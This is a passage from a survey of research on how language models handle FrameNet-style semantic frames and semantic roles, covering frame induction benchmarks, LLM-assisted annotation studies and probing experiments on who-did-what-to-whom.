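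The nearest related work, *Predicting Implicit Arguments in Procedural Video Instructions* (2025), gives a model the steps of a recipe as text, video or both. For each verb, the model has to state what the cook acts on, and where or with what, including ingredients and tools that the step doesn't mention. If one step says to chop the onions and the next says only to fry until golden, the model should supply the onions. A separate F1 score covers only the unmentioned items.

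This task goes further than FrameNet because the model has to say what the missing item is. But it is also narrower, because its roles are general ones for cooking and it doesn't test whether the verb allows the omission. FrameNet's existing annotations could support such a test. For example, a model that knows the argument structure of both verbs should be able to tell that *Kim devoured* is incomplete and *Kim ate* is not.

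## Can language models rebuild frames or do the annotators' work?

Language models have learned a good deal about situations such as buying and losing, but they don't divide them up the way FrameNet does unless researchers show them how. In most of the tests described so far, FrameNet provided the categories and the model only had to apply them. In a reconstruction test, the model has to devise the categories itself. It has to group *buy* with *purchase*, separate them from *sell*, and identify that buying involves a Buyer, Goods and Money. This test is stricter, because devising a good category is harder than recognising one. It is also harder to score fairly, because a sensible category may differ from the one FrameNet's editors chose.

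### Naming frames, roles and relations

*NutFrame* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned FrameNet's entries into three reconstruction tasks and tested six models from the early 2020s on them. GPT-4 did best overall, with the scores below.

| Task | What the model gets | What it has to supply | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame induction from words | Words such as *buy*, *client* and *purchase* | The name Commerce_buy | 16.5% | 29.4% |
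| Frame induction from a description | The frame's definition | The name Commerce_buy | 18.8% | 32.6% |
| Frame element induction | The name Commerce_buy | Buyer, Goods, Money and the other elements | 17.6% | 41.7% |
| Frame relation induction | The names of two frames | One of eight relations, or "none" | 19.7% | 26.3% |

The score for frame induction is the share of descriptions for which FrameNet's name was among the model's first five answers. GPT-4's first answer was right for only 25.5% of the descriptions, even with examples. Guo and colleagues also report the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average score when a right answer earns 1 point in first place, 1/2 in second, 1/3 in third and so on. The other two tasks are scored by F1.

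The models' frames tended to be too narrow. When the right answer was Transfer, which covers any change of possession, a model answered Commerce_goods-transfer, which covers only sales. Their frame elements tended to be too general. For the frame Standing_by, FrameNet's editors chose Protagonist and Salient_entity, while the models gave Agent and Theme, which are all-purpose roles much like Fillmore's deep cases.

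Some of the low scores come more from FrameNet's choice of names than from gaps in the models' knowledge. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one model listed 16 elements for Commerce_buy, and nine of them matched FrameNet's 15, for an F1 of 58%. The model listed Price where FrameNet has Money, which counts as one wrong answer and one missing one when names must match exactly. It also missed Imposed_purpose and Period_of_iterations, which even someone who understands buying would be unlikely to think of.

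Results for the relations were similarly mixed. GPT-4's F1 was 47% for Inheritance and 45% for Causative_of, but 12% for Perspective_on, the relation that links *buy* and *sell* to the same sale. For Using, GPT-4 scored 2.5% while ChatGPT, a weaker model overall, reached 35%, which suggests that GPT-4 misunderstood the label. Guo and colleagues also count it as a mistake that models linked Waking_up to Being_awake by Inchoative_of instead of Precedes. Inchoative_of is FrameNet's relation between a change and the state it leads to, which fits this pair, so the answer is wrong only in that the editors recorded Precedes.

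### Grouping sentences without naming anything

Frame induction more often means a task that doesn't involve naming frames. A program gets thousands of sentences, each with one verb marked, and has to group the verbs that evoke the same frame. This is clustering, which means sorting items by similarity without a list of groups to choose from. *He lost the gold medal by just .02 points* belongs with *You won the game* because both verbs evoke Finish_competition. *He lost his gold medal at the restaurant* belongs in another group because *lost* there evokes Losing.

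*FrameEOL* (Yano, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) adapts a technique in which a model sums up a sentence in one word. The prompt is an unfinished sentence, *The FrameNet frame evoked by [verb] in [sentence] is*, with the verb and the sentence filled in. The natural next word is the name of a frame. The method takes the model's embedding at *is*, the list of numbers from which the model would predict the next word, and does not generate the name itself. If the model would give two verbs the same frame name, or names with similar meanings, their embeddings should be similar.

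The researchers tried two ways of improving the embeddings. One was in-context learning, with 5, 10 or 20 completed examples before the unfinished sentence. The other was fine-tuning on about 27,500 labelled sentences, taken three at a time: an anchor *a*, a sentence *p* with the same frame, and a sentence *n* with a different one. Training reduces this quantity, where D is the distance between two embeddings and *m* is a fixed margin:

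loss = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + m, 0)

The loss is zero once the same-frame sentence is closer to the anchor than the other sentence by at least the margin. If the anchor is the sentence about losing the medal by .02 points, training moves *You won the game* closer to it and the sentence about losing the medal at the restaurant farther away.

A clustering program then puts each sentence in its own group and keeps merging the two most similar groups until the remaining groups are more than a set distance apart. The researchers chose this distance using other FrameNet sentences, so that the number of groups matched the number of frames. FrameNet therefore still determined roughly how fine the categories should be. In a two-step version, the program first groups the sentences for each verb separately and then merges groups across verbs.

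The final step is to compare the groups with FrameNet's frames, using a score called B-cubed. For each sentence, precision is the share of its group that has the same frame, counting the sentence itself. Recall is the share of all the sentences with that frame that are in its group. Suppose a program simply sorts four sentences by verb:

| Sentence | FrameNet's frame | Program's group | Precision | Recall |
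|---|---|---|---|---|
| *He lost the gold medal by just .02 points* | Finish_competition | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| *You won the game* | Finish_competition | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *He lost his gold medal at the restaurant* | Losing | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| *Kim lost her keys* | Losing | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

Average precision is 2/3 and average recall is 3/4, so the F-score, which combines them as F1 does, is 71%. Even crude sorting scores well with so few sentences, but it scores poorly on the real test sets, which had about 27,500 sentences and 434 frames each. The smallest Gemma model, given no examples, put most of the sentences into huge groups, so its recall was 89% but its precision was 3% and its F-score 6%.

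### Results in English and Japanese

The table gives F-scores for the better of the two clustering methods in each case.

| Model | Preparation | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model of the BERT type | None | 57.6% | 54.0% |
| Best model of the BERT type | Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | None | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5 examples | 57.0% | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 20 examples | 58.3% | 60.9% |
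| Llama 3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 70.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | None | 45.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 5 examples | 58.6% | 59.0% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 20 examples | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 59.4% |

Five examples raised Gemma's English score by 13 points, presumably by helping it use distinctions it already represented. Fine-tuning added about 12 more. It did more than teach the model which verbs go with which frames, because no verb appeared in both the training and the test sentences, and nearly a third of the test frames were new. As in frame identification, though, greater size helped little after fine-tuning. Gemma is some 40 times larger than the best older model but beat it by only about two points.

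In Japanese, giving a model 20 examples worked as well as fine-tuning it. Japanese FrameNet has only 3,130 annotated verbs, so the researchers could fine-tune on just 1,100 sentences. LLM-jp-3, a model built for Japanese, got the highest Japanese score, 61.3%, after fine-tuning. A linguist working on a language with no FrameNet could apparently get a useful first grouping by labelling about 20 sentences.

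FrameNet was probably in the models' training data, and the prompt includes its name. To check for memorisation, Yano and colleagues removed the word "FrameNet" from the prompt. Llama's score without examples fell by 10 points with two-step clustering and by almost 20 with one-step. With 20 examples or fine-tuning, no score changed by more than a point. They conclude that the models weren't relying on leaked information. The check doesn't establish this, because the examples in the prompt still contained FrameNet's own frame names, such as Text_creation and Change_posture, which could trigger recall of FrameNet just as well as the word itself.

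Frame induction also omits a frame's roles, such as Buyer and Seller. A program can form the groups without identifying any arguments, so a high score is evidence that a model distinguishes types of situation, but it is little evidence of whether the model represents the participants' roles.

### Frames that FrameNet doesn't have

Induction can find categories that the editors never created. Tsujimoto, Yamada and Sasano (2025), in *Semantic Frame Induction from a Real-World Corpus*, applied an earlier BERT-based method to ordinary web pages. One of the resulting groups contained sentences about streaming video. FrameNet has *stream* only as a verb for moving crowds and liquids, which is unsurprising because 90% of its verb annotations date from 2008 or earlier. Another group contained sentences about rushing somebody, such as a patient, whereas FrameNet has *rush* only for moving fast.

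A third group, with *violate*, *contravene* and *breach*, corresponds to part of FrameNet's Compliance frame. FrameNet's editors put words for obeying a rule and words for breaking it in the same frame, but the program kept the words for breaking it separate. That is an error by FrameNet's standard, though it is a reasonable way to divide the vocabulary.

Web text has no gold labels, so Tsujimoto and colleagues matched each FrameNet sentence to the most similar web sentence and assigned it to that sentence's group. The best F-score was 62.6%, compared with 67.5% when the program grouped FrameNet's sentences directly. They chose web sentences with the same verbs in the same proportions as FrameNet's, so the program could find new senses but not new verbs.

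A practical system would keep the known frames and add new ones only where needed. *Joint Identification and Induction of Semantic Frames with Scalable Semi-Supervised Graph Clustering* (Barteld, Remus and colleagues, 2026) does this by clustering labelled and unlabelled sentences together. Sentences with different labels cannot share a group. A group that contains labelled sentences takes their frame's name, and the other groups are candidates for new frames. In English and German, this produced better groups than clustering without labels.

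### Correcting a machine's first draft

New annotation at Berkeley has mostly stopped, so cheaper methods would be welcome. In *Large Language Models in Linguistic Research*, Koeva had four chat models from 2024 decide which of 137 candidate verbs evoke the Arriving frame, write three example sentences for each verb, and label the Theme and the Goal. Of the verbs Claude 3.5 Sonnet selected, 87% were correct, but it found only 58% of the verbs that belonged. A typical mistake was to illustrate the wrong sense of a verb, as in a company that *scaled back production*. The example sentences were natural but simple, usually with one clause and both roles present, so they show little of the variety that FrameNet's annotators look for. Koeva suggests using the models as a second annotator and checking everything they produce.

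In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025; presented at a workshop in May 2026) measured how starting from automatic labels affects annotators' work. Five annotators from FrameNet Brasil labelled sentences from Brazilian television news by hand, then corrected a parser's labels on sentences they had not seen before. The 311 sentences came from 12 documents. The parser, LOME, is built on a multilingual relative of BERT and was trained on about 18,000 annotated sentences in Portuguese and English. It is not a chat model, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

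| Average | People alone | Parser alone | People correcting the parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation sets per document | 129 | 126 | 160 |
| Different frames per document | 67.9 | 52.7 | 80.9 |
| Different frames per sentence | 3.8 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Required core elements labelled | 95.8% | 34.2% | 90.7% |
| Minutes per sentence | 15.0 | Not compared | 13.0 |

The parser alone was inadequate. It labelled about a third of the core elements that FrameNet's rules require, mainly because it can only label words in the sentence and so cannot record null instantiations. The annotators left 7% of its annotation sets unchanged, corrected 65% and deleted 20%.

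The parser saved annotators an average of two minutes per sentence, but they were slower with it in seven of the 12 documents. Two-thirds of the average saving came from one document, where the time fell from 19 minutes per sentence to three. The share of required core elements in that document also fell, from 93% to 72%, so the annotators may have been less thorough. They had also done all their manual work first, so some of the saving may have come from practice. A 2009 study of the same question also found no reliable time saving.

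Belcavello and colleagues see the main benefit in coverage and diversity, since assisted annotators used 13 more frames per document than unassisted ones. Part of that gain comes from one document in which the unassisted annotators labelled only three sentences, while the assisted version covers 20. Without that document, the difference shrinks to about eight frames, and the assisted annotators used no more frames per sentence than the unassisted ones.

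Belcavello and colleagues used no gold labels, because they think a sentence can have more than one legitimate analysis, so the study doesn't measure whether any of the labels were right. In *going to school*, for example, school can be the Goal of a movement or the Activity that a child begins. They instead measured how similar the labels from the three conditions were, on a scale where 1 means identical. The corrected labels scored 0.75 against those of people working alone and 0.78 against the parser's. Belcavello and colleagues take this to mean that the annotators still used their own judgement. The scores also suggest that the parser's draft influenced the annotators at least as much as their own habits did.

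Other experiments support that worry. Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same people annotate one dataset from scratch and then correct a language model's labels on another. Agreement rose sharply and the mix of labels changed, which the researchers describe as an erosion of human subjectivity. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara) reports a larger experiment, with 350 annotators, in which a model's suggestions made people more confident but no faster.

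Greater agreement can still be an improvement if annotators converge on better answers. That seems to have happened in *Automatic Suggestions Help Extending Eventive Ontology* (Straková, Fučíková and colleagues, 2026), where annotators received automatic suggestions for extending SynSemClass, a resource that groups verbs by the events they describe. The annotators agreed more with one another and with experts. The suggestions came from collections of text, not from a language model. Without expert answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether annotators who agree after seeing the same draft are right or have made the same mistake.

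### Frames written for a purpose

Tayyar Madabushi, Pellegrin and Bonial (2025), in *Generative FrameNet*, went further and had GPT-4 write the frames, aiming to retrieve the facts needed to answer school science questions. One question is how eruptions might affect plants. The facts needed include that ash clouds block sunlight and that plants die without it. A search for "eruption" or "plants" would miss the fact about ash clouds.

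GPT-4 named two to four frames for every fact, for example Gravitational_influence for a fact about tides. It compared each new frame with the five most similar existing ones to avoid duplicates, and ended with 941 frames. For each question, it then named the main frame and some related ones, and the program retrieved the facts filed under them. With 45 facts retrieved per question, this method found 47% of the facts needed, compared with 40% for search terms written by GPT-4 and 34% for ordinary keywords.

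Two linguists also compared the new frames with FrameNet's. They rated the FrameNet frames chosen by an automatic tagger too general to be useful in 17 of 25 cases. For example, the tagger had assigned Using and Causation to a statement that burning fossil fuels causes global warming. The linguists rated GPT-4's frames as usefully specific in 15 of 24 cases. They found that FrameNet lacked suitable frames for about 80% of the facts, while GPT-4's set covered all of them. As Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge, full coverage is unsurprising because GPT-4 wrote the frames for this material.

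Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues conclude from these results that the generated frames are "closer to Fillmore's originally intended definition" than FrameNet's are. The claim has some merit, since Fillmore's own examples, such as *alimony*, draw on detailed background knowledge. They also object to FrameNet's reliance on individual words, since a whole sentence can bring a situation to mind when no single word in it does.

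Frame semantics is mainly about the frames that particular words evoke, and a label such as Seasonal_variation_in_daylight is closer to a topic. It helps to find a fact about winter, but it doesn't describe how any verb in the sentence relates to its subject and object. Causation, which the linguists found too general, does describe this for *cause*, because it separates what brings something about from what results. The linguists judged how well a frame summed up a fact, so their ratings can't establish which set of frames is closer to Fillmore's theory. They also disagreed about whether GPT-4's frames were distinct. One found two suitable frames for 13 facts and could never tell the two apart, while the other found two for only three facts and always could.

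A frame can be useful for retrieval no matter who wrote it, but a test needs a standard that doesn't come from the model being tested. On NutFrame, GPT-4 lost points whenever its categories differed from the editors'. If GPT-4 had written the reference categories, the same answers would have earned a high score, even though its representation of buying would be no better. Having a different model write them helps only partly, because models are trained on much the same text and can share mistakes. FrameBench has a milder form of this problem, because GPT-5 wrote the items but people checked them. Labels made by correcting a model's draft are also not fully independent, because the draft affects what people accept. Drafts are less risky for training data, where researchers can measure the effect of errors on a separate test set that people have labelled from scratch.

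## Do language models keep track of who did what to whom?

Language models can extract who did what to whom from a sentence, but this information affects their overall representation of the sentence less than it affects people's judgements of meaning. The experiments used general roles such as agent and patient, or plain questions, rather than FrameNet's labels. They can therefore show whether a model distinguishes *The tiger punched the panther* from *The panther punched the tiger*, which have the same words and grammar, but not whether it distinguishes a Buyer from an Avenger.

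Many of these experiments examine a model's activations instead of its answers. Denning, Guo and colleagues give a good reason for this in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025). In their example, a model asked to name the agent has to know what "agent" means as well as whether the tiger or the panther threw the punch, so a wrong answer could come from not knowing either one.

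### Reading roles from activations

To probe a model for agents, researchers run sentences through it without changing its weights, train a probe to identify the agent from the activations, and test the probe on new sentences. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) explains that if a probe succeeds, researchers usually infer that the model's representations encode the property the probe was trained to detect.

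The main weakness of this inference is that the probe learns from labelled examples. A powerful enough classifier could learn to work out roles from the words and their order, and its success would then be weak evidence about what the model represents. Researchers guard against this by keeping the probe linear, which limits the computation it can do. They also train the same probe on an untrained network with random weights and count only the improvement over that. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control, in which each word gets an arbitrary label and the probe is trained to predict those labels. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real ones, a high score may only show how much the probe can memorise.

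To find out whether the model also uses the information, researchers remove or alter part of the network and see how its answers change.

In 2019, Ian Tenney and colleagues carried out the best-known early probes of roles in BERT and similar models. In their method, edge probing, a probe receives the model's activations for two parts of a sentence, such as a verb and a noun phrase, and labels the relation between them. They found information about PropBank's roles and about proto-role properties in the activations. In BERT, information about roles tended to appear in later layers than information about grammar.

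Denning and colleagues object that probes like these use ordinary text, which probably contains few hard cases. Knowing about boys and balls is enough to assign the roles in *The ball was kicked by the boy*, but *The chef was pushed by the painter* requires grammar because either person could push the other. A model can also guess many roles from position, since the subject of an active sentence is usually the agent. Sentences with reversible roles are a much better way to rule out such shortcuts, though the objection doesn't prove that the 2019 results came from them.

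### Saving the author

Denning and colleagues wrote 94 such sentences, all active, and made four variants of each. For *The lawyer saved the author*, the variants are:

| Variant | Roles | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| *The attorney rescued the writer* | Same | Same |
| *The author was saved by the lawyer* | Same | Different |
| *The author saved the lawyer* | Reversed | Same |
| *The attorney was rescued by the writer* | Reversed | Different |

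Denning and colleagues ran the sentences through four models trained only to predict words: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Persimmon (8 billion). They left out chatbots that had also been trained on human feedback because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone. To represent a whole sentence, they took the activations at the final full stop or, for BERT, at a marker at the start of the text. They then compared sentences by cosine similarity, which is highest when the numbers in two lists are in the same proportions.

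In all four models, the original sentence was more similar to the one with reversed roles than to the passive with the same meaning. The effect was weakest in Llama 2, but even there Denning and colleagues estimate that it would appear in 77% to 91% of new sets of sentences.

People showed the opposite pattern. Denning and colleagues analysed ratings from 117 participants, who scored pairs of sentences from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). They rated the passive about as similar to the original as the version with synonyms. They rated the version with reversed roles about as different from the original as the sentence in which everything had changed.

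The comparison is not quite fair. The participants answered a question about similarity, which most people would take to mean similarity of meaning, but the models were given no such question. Their activations at a full stop help predict what comes next, and carry information about wording and grammar as well as meaning. Cosine similarity combines all of this, so a model could represent the roles perfectly in a small share of its activations and still produce the same result. Denning and colleagues recognised this and designed a second experiment to look for roles in any part of the activations.

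### Twelve ways to give somebody milk

With only actives and passives, a classifier could use a trick. If the two people change places and just one of the sentences contains *by*, the roles are the same. Denning and colleagues therefore used 12 constructions, including:

- *The man gave the woman the milk.*
- *The milk was given to the woman by the man.*
- *It was the woman who the man gave the milk to.*

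Each construction also had a version in which the woman gives the milk to the man. With 50 sets of nouns and verbs, this made 1,200 sentences. The researchers called the giver the agent and the receiver the patient, although in FrameNet they would be the Donor and Recipient, and the milk would be the thing affected.

The researchers trained a linear classifier to predict whether two sentences' roles matched from the difference between their activations. They trained it on ten of the constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible splits. Most layers scored below 60%, where guessing would score 50%. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged about 63%, but its accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which constructions the researchers held out. The classifier had evidently learned something about particular constructions that didn't apply to others.

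Subtracting one sentence's activations from the other's may make these scores understate what the activations contain. If one activation is +1 when the man gives the milk and −1 when the woman does, the subtraction gives 0 for a matching pair but +2 or −2 for a reversed pair, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single cut-off, so it can't put 0 on one side and both +2 and −2 on the other. Unless the subtraction always runs in the same direction for reversed pairs, the classifier could do badly even if the model clearly records the giver. Training a probe to identify the giver in each sentence would avoid the problem. Denning and colleagues acknowledge that a nonlinear classifier might find more.

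They had more success with attention heads, the components that determine how much each word's representation takes from every other word's. They tested only BERT's 144 heads, because the other models can't use later words and the roles in some constructions become clear only at the end. The classifier's only input was the weights that a head assigned between the verb and the nouns.

Accuracy with the best attention head was 79%. It hardly changed with the grammar: it was 80% for sentences that shared all the grammatical features the researchers varied and 78% for those that differed in three. In most constructions, this head's attention from the verb was stronger to the giver than to the receiver, wherever the two appeared in the sentence. Picking the best of 144 heads inflates the score a little, but several others also did well, and the result remained significant after a correction for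 the number of tests.

For comparison, about 70% of participants rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. The participants didn't have to say who gave the milk, so this figure doesn't measure how well people understand such sentences, and BERT's 79% is not evidence that it identifies roles better than people do. Denning and colleagues did not switch the head off to see whether BERT's predictions got worse, so the experiment shows that BERT extracts the roles but not what it does with them.

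### Attaching words to roles

The full stop seems to carry more information about the sentence in newer models. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B on sentences such as *The actor will see the chef*, built from 77 occupations and five verbs. Linear probes recovered the subject, verb and object from the activations at the full stop with high accuracy.

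Zhang and McCoy also tested a theory of how a model could store this information. If it simply added up a list of numbers for each word, *The actor will see the chef* and *The chef will see the actor* would have the same total. The theory is that each word is first combined with its role:

actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

Each word and each role has its own list of numbers, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other. Swapping the actor and the chef now changes the total, and anyone who knows the lists for the roles can work backwards from the total to find which word has which role. Zhang and McCoy fitted a formula of this form, followed by a linear transformation, to the activations of each model. The formula accounted for more than 60% of the variation in all three.

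These models clearly record which occupation came before the verb and which came after. The experiment can't show that they record who did what, because every sentence had the same word order. The actor is the subject, the one who sees and the second word of the sentence, so a model that only attached words to positions would give the same results. Adding passive sentences such as *The chef will be seen by the actor* would test this. If the models record who did what, a probe for the one who sees should still find the actor, although the chef is now the subject and the second word.

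### How much comes from predicting text?

Griffiths and Musolesi wanted to know how much models learn about roles from predicting text and how much from training on roles directly. They trained four small models on Wikipedia articles, with 0.4 million to 57 million weights, not counting the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words before the model processes their context). They gave each model a QA-SRL question and a sentence, and used a linear probe to mark where the answer started and ended. For example, in *The dog took a long walk in the park*, the answer to *Who took a walk?* is *the dog*. F1 here measures how many words the marked answer shares with the gold answer, so a partly correct answer earns some credit.

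| Weights | Random network | Trained on text, then frozen | Fine-tuned on QA-SRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 24.2% | 36.4% | 44.6% |
| 3.2 million | 25.3% | 39.6% | 53.3% |
| 18.9 million | 25.5% | 43.6% | 63.8% |
| 56.7 million | 26.1% | 44.7% | 65.8% |

By this measure, training on text raised scores by 12 to 19 points, and fine-tuning added another 8 to 21. The gain from fine-tuning grew faster with model size than the gain from training on text.

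The "frozen" models were only partly frozen, however, because Griffiths and Musolesi let the embeddings change while the probe trained. They did this because the input had a marker between the question and the sentence, and the models had not been trained on a marker used that way. Training could therefore adjust the embeddings of about 30,000 words and word pieces to the task. Griffiths and Musolesi reply that a word has the same embedding wherever it appears, as *dog* does in *The dog bit the child* and *The child bit the dog*, so only the frozen layers can determine which one did the biting.

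That is true of sentences about biting, but many QA-SRL questions are easier. The answer to *Where did someone take a walk?* must be a place, and *in the park* is the only place in the sentence. Embeddings that marked which words refer to places, times and people would help with such questions even if the model couldn't tell the biter from the bitten.

Griffiths and Musolesi therefore ran a stricter test in which only the marker's embedding could change. Training on text now raised scores by 2.7 and 3.6 points in the two larger models and made no reliable difference in the two smaller ones. Most of the original advantage depended on adjusting the embeddings. This test may be too strict, since a single marker has to encode everything the model learns about the format of the task. Probes of individual layers, trained before any exposure to QA-SRL, also found role information. They scored about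 ten points higher on the layers that combine words than on the embeddings alone. Even very small models therefore seem to learn something about roles from text, though less than the scores in the table suggest.

### Removing neurons

To test whether the models use this information, Griffiths and Musolesi looked for neurons, the individual units of the network, whose activity was associated with a particular role. They set those neurons' weights to zero, fine-tuned the model and measured its F1 on that role. Without the neurons for agents, F1 on agents fell by 2.9 points in the smallest model and 1.9 in the next, but rose by 1.9 and 14.4 points in the two larger ones. They interpret the increases as a sign that these neurons had begun to interfere with the task.

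The 14-point rise is weak evidence for that interpretation. It comes from a single run, and the model's F1 on agents before the removal was only 9.6%, although the fully fine-tuned model scored 65.8% on the whole test. Griffiths and Musolesi got more reliable results from two existing families of models, GPT-2 and Pythia, with five runs each. For these models, they trained a probe, then removed the neurons without further training. Removing random neurons had almost no effect.

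| Model | Weights | Change in F1 on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 points |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | −9.4 points |
| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 points |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | −0.8 points |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 points |

The neurons clearly mattered in the smallest model of each family. The effect disappeared in the larger models, where a half-point change is within the margin of error and does not show a benefit. Larger models may spread information about agents over more neurons. The procedure may also contribute, because it selected at most 20 neurons per layer, a smaller share of a larger network.

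The results were different for neurons linked to time expressions. Removing them lowered GPT-2 Small's score on time expressions by only half a point but lowered GPT-2 Medium's by almost four. Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole components, and report that more of them contribute in larger models. About 2 of the smallest model's 4 components accounted for 80% of the effect on agents, compared with 21 of GPT-2 Medium's 48. But the proportion fell from 58% to 44%, so this is not good evidence that role information becomes more spread out as models grow.

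### Brain activity and word order

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026) compares language models with the human brain, using brain scans of 30 people reading 108 sentences. The sentences form six groups of 18, and those within a group share many of the same words. One group starts from *The cameraman brought the equipment to the director*. In one variant the cameraman sells the equipment instead, and in another the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

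For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the brain activity was and how similar a model's representations were. They then correlated the two sets of similarities. A negative correlation means that pairs with more similar model representations tend to have less similar brain activity.

They compared four main ways of representing a sentence. One averages the vectors (lists of numbers) for its words, ignoring their order. Another uses the activations of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, averaged over five systems, including one from OpenAI. A third draws a graph of how the concepts in the sentence relate. The fourth sorts the words by general roles such as Agent, Patient and Theme, then compares two sentences role by role. In a separate study, 486 people rated the similarity of the same sentences. The table gives the correlations for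 the 918 pairs within the six groups.

| Representation | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the words | −0.20 | 0.44 |
| Transformers | −0.05 | 0.66 |
| Graph of the meaning | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Words sorted by role | 0.07 | 0.68 |

The transformers matched the brain better than the average of the words did, but worse than the two methods that represent roles explicitly. Like the models in the study by Denning and colleagues, they rated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The researchers also found negative correlations in nearly every layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.

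All the correlations with brain activity are small, and it is not clear what a high one would mean. People's ratings were almost uncorrelated with brain activity, so a model could agree with people about what sentences mean and still do badly on this measure. Fodor and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the tasks differed: the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. Sorting words by role is barely better than using transformers when people's ratings are the standard.

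The researchers also asked GPT-4 to rate the pairs, and its ratings correlated with people's at 0.84, the highest of any method. They used GPT-4 to sort the words by role too, so the method that best matched the brain on these pairs relied on a language model to identify who did what to whom. Fodor and colleagues stress that their results do not show that transformers fail to represent roles. They conclude that transformers don't combine information about roles into a representation of the sentence the way the brain does, which fits what Denning and colleagues found.

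Earlier studies showed that language models' activations can predict brain activity, and some researchers took this as a sign that models and brains process language similarly. Fodor and Wehbe (2026) examined the sources of these predictions using brain scans of three people who listened to about 20 hours of stories. They attribute about 60% of the explained variation to words and their senses, and 30% to grammar and semantic roles. A model can therefore predict a good deal of brain activity even if its activations only weakly reflect who did what.

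### Did the wineskins mean to break?

Spaulding and colleagues asked models directly, using PropBank's labels and proto-role properties such as acting by choice and changing state. In their main test, GPT-4o received a sentence with the verb and its arguments marked, and PropBank's description of the verb's roles. It labelled 93.6% of 44,609 arguments correctly, including 95.0% of the Arg0s and 94.4% of the Arg1s. This is much easier than labelling FrameNet's arguments, because GPT-4o did not have to find the phrases and had only a few roles to choose from. When it had to do every step itself, including finding the verbs, fewer than a quarter of its answers were completely right.

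Showing GPT-4o one argument at a time reduced its accuracy on Arg0s to 78.9%. Spaulding and colleagues suggest that showing the model all the arguments together stops it from giving two of them the same role. If so, GPT-4o identifies the agent partly by comparing the participants, which is also how the subject is chosen in Dowty's theory.

GPT-4o's answers about properties also fitted its role labels. The table shows how it labelled the arguments that it judged to have each property.

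| GPT-4o's judgement | Labelled Arg0 | Labelled Arg1 |
|---|---|---|
| Made the event happen | 90.5% | 6.0% |
| Acted by choice | 77.5% | 15.2% |
| Was aware of being involved | 64.8% | 23.5% |
| Changed possession | 7.1% | 79.2% |
| Changed state | 8.3% | 70.8% |
| Changed location | 29.6% | 53.2% |

Spaulding and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4o encodes event roles in a structure like the one linguists have proposed. Dowty's theory predicts this pattern, but GPT-4o gave both kinds of answer in the same response and may have adjusted one to fit the other. A model that treated every subject as an agent, and every agent as acting by choice, would also give consistent answers.

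Some of GPT-4o's errors look like they come from that shortcut. Half of the Arg1s it got wrong were subjects, the usual position for an agent. In a sentence about wineskins, *They would break, the wine would spill out*, it labelled *They* as Arg0, although the wineskins don't break anything. It got this sentence right only when the prompt also asked about properties, but on the full set of arguments, asking about properties lowered its accuracy by two to five points.

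In another sentence, *desktop computer screens displayed the London market's major barometer*, GPT-4o mislabelled the screens in every version of the test, mostly as Arg0. The correct label was Arg2, which PropBank describes for this verb only as "location". GPT-4o sometimes chose Arg0 even when its output stated that the screens had not caused the event or acted by choice. It described the situation sensibly but matched that description to the wrong PropBank number.

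The models' answers about properties were fairly accurate when the question made sense for the argument. GPT-4o had F1 scores of 81% and 79% on two sets of human judgements when the researchers left out questions that the annotators had marked as inapplicable. OLMo 2, with only 7 billion weights, scored 82% and 80%. Spaulding and colleagues confirmed that its public training data did not include the test data, so it can't have memorised the answers. GPT-4o's scores fell to 61% and 68% when inapplicable questions were counted as "no", partly because a model then loses points for saying that an abstract thing such as a percentage changed location.

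### Do the results apply to current models?

Roles may well have little influence on overall similarity in larger models too. Denning and colleagues found this in BERT and in a model about 70 times the size, and Llama 3 showed a similar weakness in the brain study. But in each case the model was only processing a sentence. GPT-4's ratings show that a model can give roles much more weight when a question requires it, so the similarity of activations is a poor guide to what a model can do with a sentence.

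The results about individual neurons are much less likely to carry over to current models, which have billions of weights. The effect of removing agent neurons had already vanished by 355 million. The most informative layer also varies between models. It was 92% of the way through GPT-2 Small but 42% of the way through the largest Pythia model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* reports that researchers most often probe the last layer of large models, which could miss information that is clearer in the middle.

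The studies also leave out the strongest models. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of closed models such as GPT-5, so they must rely on answers to prompts. Zhang and McCoy's results, the most recent evidence from inside open models, don't separate roles from word order.

No 2026 study appears to have trained probes on FrameNet's labels. *Explaining Black-box Language Models with Knowledge Probing Systems* (2025) uses frames and their elements to create questions about what a text leaves unsaid. Despite the word "Probing" in its title, it doesn't train a probe to read those elements from activations.

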